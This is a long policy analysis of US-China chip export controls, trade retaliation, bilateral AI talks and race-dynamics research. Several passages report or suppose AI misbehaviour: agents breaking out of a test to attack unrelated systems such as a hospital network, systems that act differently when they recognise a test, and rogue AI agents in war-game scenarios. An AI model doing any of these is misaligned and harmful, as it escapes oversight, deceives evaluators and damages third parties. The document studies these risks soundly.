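On 12 October the Chinese ministry said it was responding to a string of new restrictions that Washington had introduced in the weeks since the Madrid talks. It named the ownership rule, which it said affected thousands of Chinese companies. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, rejected this explanation and called the Chinese controls a "global supply-chain power grab". He was right to doubt that the ownership rule explained the contents of the controls. Officials could hardly have drafted several linked regulations with worldwide reach in nine days that included a national holiday, and the ministry said it had notified other governments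 beforehand. Most likely, China had prepared the controls for later use and introduced them early because of the ownership rule.

Negotiators met again in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. On 1 November the US government set out the terms in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*. Together with the Chinese notices that followed, they came to this:

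| | Suspended or withdrawn | Left in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The ownership rule and port fees on Chinese shipping, each for a year; 10 percentage points of tariffs | The controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools |
| China | The controls of 9 October and the mineral ban of December 2024, each for about a year; retaliatory tariffs; investigations of American chip firms | Licences for the seven rare earths of April 2025; the ban on dual-use exports to the US military |

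China also promised to buy soybeans and to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

### Escalation or bargaining?

Critics of denial can read these weeks as a clear case of escalation. One American rule, aimed at a loophole, led to Chinese controls that threatened car and chip factories on several continents, and then to a tariff threat that could have stopped most trade between the two countries. Each government now knows that the other has such measures ready. The rules are only suspended, and both governments can restore them at short notice.

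On the other reading, the two sides were bargaining, and retaliation made the bargain possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ownership rule benefited Washington by 3 and harmed Beijing by 10, while the rare earth controls benefited Beijing by 2 and harmed Washington by 15. Before 9 October, Washington had no reason to give up its rule. Afterwards, both sides could gain by backing down together, since Washington would give up 3 to avoid losing 15 and Beijing would give up 2 to avoid losing 10.

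The bargaining account fits the outcome better. Neither government carried out its largest threat, tariffs ended lower than they had been in September, and Washington kept the ownership rule suspended for more than a year. Harding (2026) reported in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that neither side announced new export controls or tariffs when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Harding called the truce "fragile but intact".

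But each government also has a reason to invent new restrictions, because it can trade them away later. Such a bargain also requires both leaders to want a deal at the same time. If Trump had carried out his threat on 1 November, historians would probably say the ownership rule started a trade rupture.

The deal also left the older chip controls in place. China and the United States each set aside their newest measure, and Huawei and Nvidia were in much the same position afterwards. During the calm year that followed, Beijing still kept most of the licensed H200 chips out of the country, and better relations did not noticeably weaken its desire for domestic chips.

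### The truce in 2026

American officials overstated how much the truce relaxed China's controls. The White House promised "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", but China suspended particular notices and kept its licensing system. Six months later the White House was still asking for relief, and after the May summit it announced that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths. Harding mentions two American companies, Coherent and GE Aerospace, that had trouble obtaining the minerals.

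China continued to retaliate, but on a smaller scale. In August 2026 its commerce ministry tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States, banned dealings with six American organisations and opened a security review of imported printers. It blamed repeated restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, since the Busan meeting. The ministry called its measures "overall restrained" and warned of more if the United States introduced new restrictions on Chinese organisations, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

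The main suspensions were due to lapse in November 2026. Both governments extended them, but only for two months:

| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US ownership rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare earth controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

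The matching dates suggest that the two sides had agreed on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the notice for its rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), on 5 November, and both governments published their extensions on 9 November. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the Chinese extension as part of a broader pause during negotiations over a lasting trade deal. Beijing also extended its pause on measures against 11 blacklisted American organisations, which the Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) links to trade talks held in the United States in September. Short extensions keep the negotiations under pressure because each side can soon let its controls return if it is unhappy with the result.

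### Beijing's answer to the remote access rule

The US government announced the rule on rented compute on 16 November, a week after these extensions and days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Two Chinese ministries replied the next day.

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It asked Washington to return to consultation and said China would take countermeasures if the US insisted on "going its own way", according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was harsher, calling the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promising "necessary" steps, as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry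 specified a measure or gave a date.

China does not appear to have retaliated against the rule in the following weeks. On 24 November, it extended the pause on its mineral ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in the Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In December 2024, by contrast, China had retaliated within a day.

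China may have had several reasons for its restraint. It was hosting Trump and wanted a trade deal. Existing data centres also have until about 17 February 2027 to comply, so Chinese companies may not yet have lost much compute. Beijing may also mind the rule less than it admits, because a Chinese laboratory that cannot rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has to buy more from Huawei. Beijing has tried to achieve the same result by holding up H200 imports.

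### Allies that make the machines

Restrictions on chipmaking machines depend on the Netherlands and Japan, and the United States has pressed both governments for years. The Dutch government has withheld licences to export extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished agreement on older equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Dutch limits followed in September. In the autumn of 2023 BIS also claimed control over some ASML machines that the Dutch government still allowed the company to sell. A year later the Dutch government took back those licensing decisions by requiring its own licences for the machines, which also brought its rules closer to the American ones.

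Japan and the Netherlands had a lot to lose from restricting exports to China. Customers in China bought 49% of the machines that the Dutch company ASML sold in the second quarter of 2024. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it tightened its controls further, and that Toyota was worried about its supply of minerals. When the United States extended its controls over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments had comparable controls.

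In 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which would give allied governments a deadline to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If a government missed the deadline, the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to impose the limits on that country's companies. Supporters can cite Bonnet and colleagues' finding that other countries' sales of this equipment to China jumped. American toolmakers also complain that they lose sales to foreign competitors.

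The bill could close that gap, but the United States would be giving its allies an ultimatum instead of negotiating with them. President Reagan had to withdraw a similar ban over the Soviet gas pipeline when European governments resisted. The Dutch might give way more easily because ASML's machines contain many American parts, though they would bear most of any Chinese retaliation.

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the ownership rule would have covered it. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. On 30 September, the day the rule was published, the Dutch minister for economic affairs issued an order giving himself power over the company's decisions. He said he was protecting European supplies from mismanagement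 and denied acting for the United States. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, and Honda had to stop a plant in Mexico for lack of parts. The shortage eased only after China promised, as part of the truce with Trump, to let the exports resume. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

### The countries in the lower tiers

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offended many governments outside the dispute between the United States and China. It gave 18 allies nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips and capped large purchases by most other countries, at first at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country over three years. Only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union were among the 18. The caps applied to Poland, Portugal and Greece, all members of NATO, and to Israel, Switzerland and India. The European Commission protested the day the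 White House announced the rule, arguing that the whole Union should be able to buy without limits.

When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, BIS argued that the rule would have harmed American relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The US government thus accepted part of the critics' case, at least about the previous administration's policy. The example clearly links restriction to strained relations, though with friendly countries.

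The November 2026 rule singles out only five countries. The three whose leaders or officials have responded most publicly have mostly complained about particular terms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but can help American officials make checks there. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reported that Singapore had already done so in June 2025, when BIS inspected Megaspeed. Wong expected to manage the effect on trade because most chips that sellers record as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Tham cites 2025 figures showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of its chips. The two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore.

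Malaysia has more at stake because it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), and projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once they were clear. But he objected to accusations without proof and said Washington should identify any companies that were re-exporting chips, AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported.

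Johari said on 12 November, four days before the US announcement, that Malaysia's government was already considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips they use (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*). The new US rule can't have prompted the idea, though years of American pressure over smuggling probably did.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported his view that Washington may set conditions for American companies in Malaysia but not for Chinese or other foreign investors, who must remain free to make chips there for their own markets. He described a condition that American firms export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, whereas the BIS rule covers advanced chips entering Malaysia. He may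 have meant another part of the trade talks, or been presenting the rule to parliament in a form easier to accept.

People in Brazil wondered why the country was on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) identifies the most likely reason as a data centre being built at the port of Pecém to serve TikTok, the Chinese-founded video app. The licences could delay a supercomputer that the federal government wants to buy, according to Queiroz (2026) in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. Needing Washington's permission for such a purchase gives Brazil some reason to consider other suppliers, but Huawei currently has few chips to spare for export.

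### Cause and coincidence

A list of matched events can mislead, because it leaves out restrictions that drew no quick response. BIS tightened its technology controls on China in seven main steps: the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, the Diffusion Rule, the H20 licence requirement, the ownership rule and the remote access rule. China announced new mineral controls within ten days of three of them. If its eight mineral announcements had fallen at random over the 1,520 days since October 2022, the average number in seven ten-day periods would have been

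7 × 10 × 8 ÷ 1,520 ≈ 0.4.

Three such cases out of seven would be very unlikely by chance. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because both governments also tend to act shortly before summits and trade talks. But it supports the view that Beijing retaliates against chip controls, and the other four cases suggest that it chooses when to do so.

Official explanations are weak evidence of motive. China's notices on minerals cite national security whatever the occasion, as American rules do. Beijing also uses the same tools in unrelated disputes. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japan's armed forces after Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China might have imposed some of the controls that followed American chip rules even without those rules, a little later and with a different justification.

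Relations between governments can worsen without any AI lab speeding up, so even a proven case of retaliation does not prove that the race has accelerated. China's ban on gallium exports does not show whether Beijing gave its AI developers more money because of American controls, or whether anyone shortened a safety test. It also does not measure enmity as the race models define it, which is how bad each side thinks it would be if the other won. Two governments can trade threats over magnets for years without changing their views on that.

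The next few months may bring new evidence, but it will be hard to interpret. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, the pause on the mineral ban ends on 27 January, and the deadline for existing data centres is in February. On 25 November, the US government also announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, according to Alaska Native News. If China lets its rare earth controls return in January, the chip rule and the tariff will both be plausible causes.

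## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China kept talking about AI during these disputes, and the talks have produced a few commitments. In 2024 they agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has promised to develop AI more slowly, and none of the commitments covers chips.

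### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Officials from both countries did so in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later spoke for Anthropic in the Senate, led the American delegation with a colleague from the State Department. Yang Tao, the Chinese diplomat responsible for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said that the delegations compared approaches to AI safety and that the US side raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they took a stern position on American restrictions in AI. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

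Biden and Xi met once more, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported, in nearly the same words, that the two men had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2022, so the commitment was new mainly for China.

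The Lima promise is narrow, because it still allows an AI system to interpret the radar data, recommend a strike and leave a president four minutes to decide, as long as the president gives the order. Neither side can check that the other complies, because nuclear command systems are among governments' most closely guarded secrets. But neither had much reason to cheat, since presumably neither leader wanted a machine to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike.

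### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The AI talks lapsed when Biden left office. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch a new round on AI safety. Neither side signed anything on AI at the summit, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence, at the end of a report on trade. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The US had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree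 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) treats these talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue. This overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva, but it may explain why both governments later referred to the "next" exchange.

Trump played down AI on the day he received Xi at the White House, saying that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). That described China's position poorly, since Xi used the visit to call for safeguards that keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

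The summit seemed at first to have ended without any formal agreement on AI. Then, late on 25 September, the White House published a list of results that included two commitments on the subject, and the Chinese government followed the next day. An article on the ChinaTechNews site, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both texts:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
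|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them. These two commitments are therefore as firm as the one from Lima, although they only oblige the governments to talk. The remaining difference is that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, published a few hours later, kept "AI". This is a small reason for caution about American summaries of what China has accepted.

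The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Neither government has publicly explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. In a speech released on 11 November, Bessent gave no start date or procedure for handling alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, there was still no public information about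 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose that AI agents at an American company break out of a test and enter the network of a Chinese hospital, much as OpenAI's agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States and suspect an American intelligence agency. A prompt warning from the U.S. government could keep China from retaliating for an accident. But the company would first have to notice the breakout and report it to the government, and an official there would need the authority to tell the Chinese government that same night.

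Beijing would then have to believe the warning, even though a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The sender would also admit that one of its companies had lost control of its software and reveal something about what that software can do. Both governments will therefore be tempted to keep quiet about the incidents that matter most. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Exchanging minor alerts every month would at least give each side some experience of whether the other's warnings turn out to be true.

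Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposes an easy start that he calls "selective sharing". The two sides would start by sharing limited information about incidents that concern them, some of it already public, without first negotiating detailed disclosure rules. Chan spoke at an October event that China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers. He hoped the first November meeting would produce a regular, structured dialogue and some way to communicate about cross-border incidents.

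It is unclear whether that meeting took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But neither his reported remarks after the summit nor the official Chinese account mentions a separate session or the opening of the channel. The presidents' own conversation may have had to serve as the November exchange.

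If the experts do meet, testing is a promising subject. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another speaker at the October event, gave the example of AI systems that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Such a system could pass its safety tests and then misbehave in use, and neither country gains if the other fails to notice. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, sharing safety research can raise the risk by making states more willing to deploy. Better tests are less likely to have that effect, since they sometimes show that a system is more dangerous than its developer believed.

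### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

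Bessent was more specific the next day, in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the promise, and they differ in strength:

- humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes";
- the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

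Taken literally, the first would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the last would allow that drone if a person had ordered the operation it was part of.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no military promise. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it includes civilian AI, but it is Xi's view of what should happen, whereas Bessent was describing something both men had agreed. The same account does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, so Chinese officials were willing to list results but did not list the agreement Bessent described.

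Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts do not contradict each other. Xi may have agreed only in general terms, and Bessent may then have presented a friendly exchange as an achievement. Or Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described but preferred not to commit China's armed forces in public. Outsiders can't tell which. The Lima statement is a much firmer commitment because both governments published it. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

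Even a published promise would need to define "involved". A naval officer who switches on a ship's defensive guns and lets them choose which incoming missiles to shoot is involved in one sense. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. China has told the United Nations that it considers some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but the features it lists, such as being impossible to stop once started, are ones few armies would want. Both governments could keep the Shenzhen promise without changing their plans. In February 2026, both had declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

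Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued one joint text at Shenzhen, after a separate meeting of the three. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

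### Chip controls and the summit calendar

Washington announced its limits on rented compute three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. Beijing protested, as described above, but Xi still went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither government called off the meeting or dropped AI from the agenda, which suggests that denying China compute does not make cooperation impossible.

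Earlier restrictions give more cases to compare:

| US restriction | Next meeting of the presidents | Time between | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Bali, 14 November 2022 | 38 days | None |
| Tighter chip limits, 17 October 2023 | Near San Francisco, 15 November 2023 | 29 days | Agreement to hold talks |
| Three rules, December 2024 to April 2025 | Busan, 30 October 2025 | 6 to 11 months | None |
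| Ownership rule, 30 September 2025 | Busan, 30 October 2025 | 30 days | None |
| Remote access rule, 16 November 2026 | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 3 days | "Minimum guardrails" and, in Bessent's account, the military promise |

Four of the seven restrictions came less than six weeks before a summit, and two of those summits produced something on AI. This timing is weak evidence that the United States can restrict chip exports and still hold productive talks with China. The two presidents usually meet in the autumn, around the G20 and Asia-Pacific leaders' meetings, and most of the American rules also came out in the autumn. Restrictions and summits would therefore fall close together even if chip controls did a lot of damage to the talks.

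Shenzhen by itself is a weak test for another reason. Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders and wanted a trade deal, so he would almost certainly have met Trump whatever he thought of the new rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that chip controls seriously damage cooperation and that they don't. If they do, the chance that the meeting goes ahead is 85%, and if they don't, it is 97%. Once the meeting has taken place, the probability of serious damage is

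0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.97) ≈ 47%,

which is hardly any change from 50%.

China has broken off talks with the United States to punish it over Taiwan. In August 2022 it cancelled military dialogues and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. However, it does not seem to have suspended an AI dialogue in response to a chip rule. The Busan summit came closest to failing, but it was Trump who threatened to stay away, after China retaliated with its rare earth controls.

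Denial could still reduce how much the two sides agree to once they are negotiating. The commitments so far require neither country to give up any capability, and both would probably have done most of these things anyway. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides may want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy. He gave farm trade as an example and contrasted it with AI and chip controls. Nobody knows whether China would have offered more on AI if Washington had held back its rule.

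### What each side wants

American officials want to know more about Chinese AI, and former officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable aim for the United States, but it gives China a reason to send diplomats instead of engineers. Bessent wants to share warnings and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he also wants the United States to stay ahead and does not want limits on American developers. After Shenzhen he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

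China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Regular talks recognize China as one of two countries that manage the technology together. That recognition matters to the Chinese government, which complains that the United States is trying to hold it back. Chan thinks official talks matter because they show Chinese experts that the leadership approves of the subject.

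Xi has now called for human control of AI at two summits in two months. This is weak evidence against Amodei's assumption that China would be less careful, because a country that is behind has good reason to recommend caution to the country in front, and because Chinese companies may act differently. If Chinese leaders do fear losing control of AI, their enmity, as the race models define it, is lower than their angry statements about chips suggest.

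China has asked for relief from American controls, mostly outside the talks on AI safety. When Xi and Biden met in 2023 and agreed to discuss AI, Xi also called on Biden to lift unilateral sanctions. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. The request fits Epoch AI's finding that memory limits Huawei's output. Relief on finished chips would matter less to Beijing, which has been keeping licensed H200s out of the country. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China does not mention chips and asks only that the two sides "address each other's concerns" on trade.

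Beijing has not publicly offered to limit its AI in exchange for looser chip controls, or made the dialogue depend on them. Washington has not offered such a trade either, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The bargain that Goldstein and Salib recommend, in which the United States would use its power over China's chip supply to obtain a mutual slowdown, therefore remains untested. The two countries hold separate talks on safety and chips, often attended by the same officials. Keeping the talks separate protects those on safety from trade disputes, but leaves the United States with nothing to offer for a commitment that would require China to give something up.

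Most specialists expect little more for now. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) describes a sweeping agreement to slow AI as unlikely but sees an opening for agreement on the most dangerous risks. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), Ryan Hass of Brookings and R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years, discuss what those risks might be. Both countries worry about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. James Lewis, a former American negotiator who spoke at the same October event as Chan, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

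### The wider forums

Most governments have no part in these talks and have been building their own forums. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all members, with sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. China supports a central role for the UN. The United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members.

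In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai, to help countries share AI technology and agree on rules. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published its AI Action Plan, which called for exporting American AI systems to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Roytburg describes China as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Countries that build their public services on free Chinese models may well prefer China's organisation.

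The Trump administration objects to global AI rules, no matter who writes them. Three days after the White House announced the dialogue with China, Stan reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has asked the G20, which it chairs this year, not to govern AI.

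These rival forums probably add a little to the tension between the two countries. Each gives one government a platform to portray the other as a hegemon or a censor, and each new member looks like a gain for the side that recruited it. But there is little sign that either government develops AI faster because of them. The two governments are competing for customers, standards and prestige, and in 2024 they still supported each other's AI resolutions in the General Assembly. The forums may do more harm later if the two ever want a limit on AI that also binds other countries. They would first have to agree on where to negotiate it, and each has spent years criticising the other's preferred venue.

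Autonomous weapons are the exception, because the great powers still work on them in the same forum. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

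The conference works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China all had to allow the decision, and any of them can block the result. The drafting is also a way to test Bessent's account from Shenzhen that Trump and Xi agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. If they did, their diplomats could propose that wording in Geneva and have it in writing within two years.

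## Exercises, laboratory games, surveys and studies of race rhetoric

No American or Chinese president has yet had to choose, during a crisis, between slowing AI down and trying to pull ahead, so researchers have put other people in that position. Some run exercises in which experts play governments and companies, and others pay volunteers to compete in simplified races. Pollsters ask citizens what they want their leaders to do.

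### Playing governments

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early exercise of this kind, which had by then been run at 30 events. Its designers wanted to explore plausible futures, find critical decisions and teach people about AI strategy. The game grew into Intelligence Rising, which its facilitators ran 43 times over four years. Four or more teams play governments or technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Each team tries to gather researchers, compute and data, and decides what to build with them.

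Countries in these games repeatedly reached agreements but struggled to maintain them. The facilitators also noticed that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the game less stable. This resembles the critics' case against chip controls, but disruptions can also have other causes, such as a war over Taiwan. The facilitators reported their impressions and did not compare otherwise identical games with and without a disruption. Racing between teams in Intelligence Rising is also weak evidence that countries would race, because the game starts from conditions that resemble a race.

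Two tabletop exercises by the AI Futures Project come closer to comparing American and Chinese leadership. In one, the American government is unusually competent, fears losing control of AI, and leads an agreement to pause development for as long as possible. In the other, the Chinese government has that competence and fear, and American companies behave as the players expect them to. One player acts for the AI systems and draws their goals at random, so they may not want what their developers intended. According to someone who played in both exercises, humans won easily under American leadership, and the AI systems won easily under Chinese leadership.

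The compute gap explains much of the difference. When the United States proposed the pause, it could expect to win a race if the talks failed, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed one, it had little to offer a front-runner that was not worried, and even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it. A lead in compute therefore helped to get an agreement, as Goldstein and Salib hope, but only when the leader wanted one. One game of each kind is weak evidence for this, and China might have done better by pressing for a deal earlier.

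Missiles also destroyed many data centres during the game with Chinese leadership. Taiwan then became more valuable, because a month of its chip production made up a larger share of the remaining compute. The theory of deterrence by sabotage usually omits this drawback of an attack.

RAND's exercises put players in the roles of senior advisers to the American president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. The players learn from intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

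Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. In the race models' terms, the first group had high enmity and the second low enmity. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive steps, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

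Six groups are too few to show how common each view is in Washington, and the players held American roles, so their choices can't show how Beijing would respond. The exercise is better evidence about what advisers would need to know. Players had to decide whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true when the company had already asked for help. Real advisers would face the same difficulty and might have no better information.

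*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another RAND exercise, this one about an accident, in which simulated advisers respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The scenario has seemed much more realistic since the incident at OpenAI in 2026.

### Choosing between speed and safety for money

Laboratory experiments are less realistic than these exercises, but researchers can set the rewards exactly and run the same race many times. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online, 44% of them from South Africa. They paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development under these rules:

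- Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
- Unsafe also earns 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival does.
- The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.
- The player who is further ahead at the end receives a prize of 100 units, and players who tie split it.
- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

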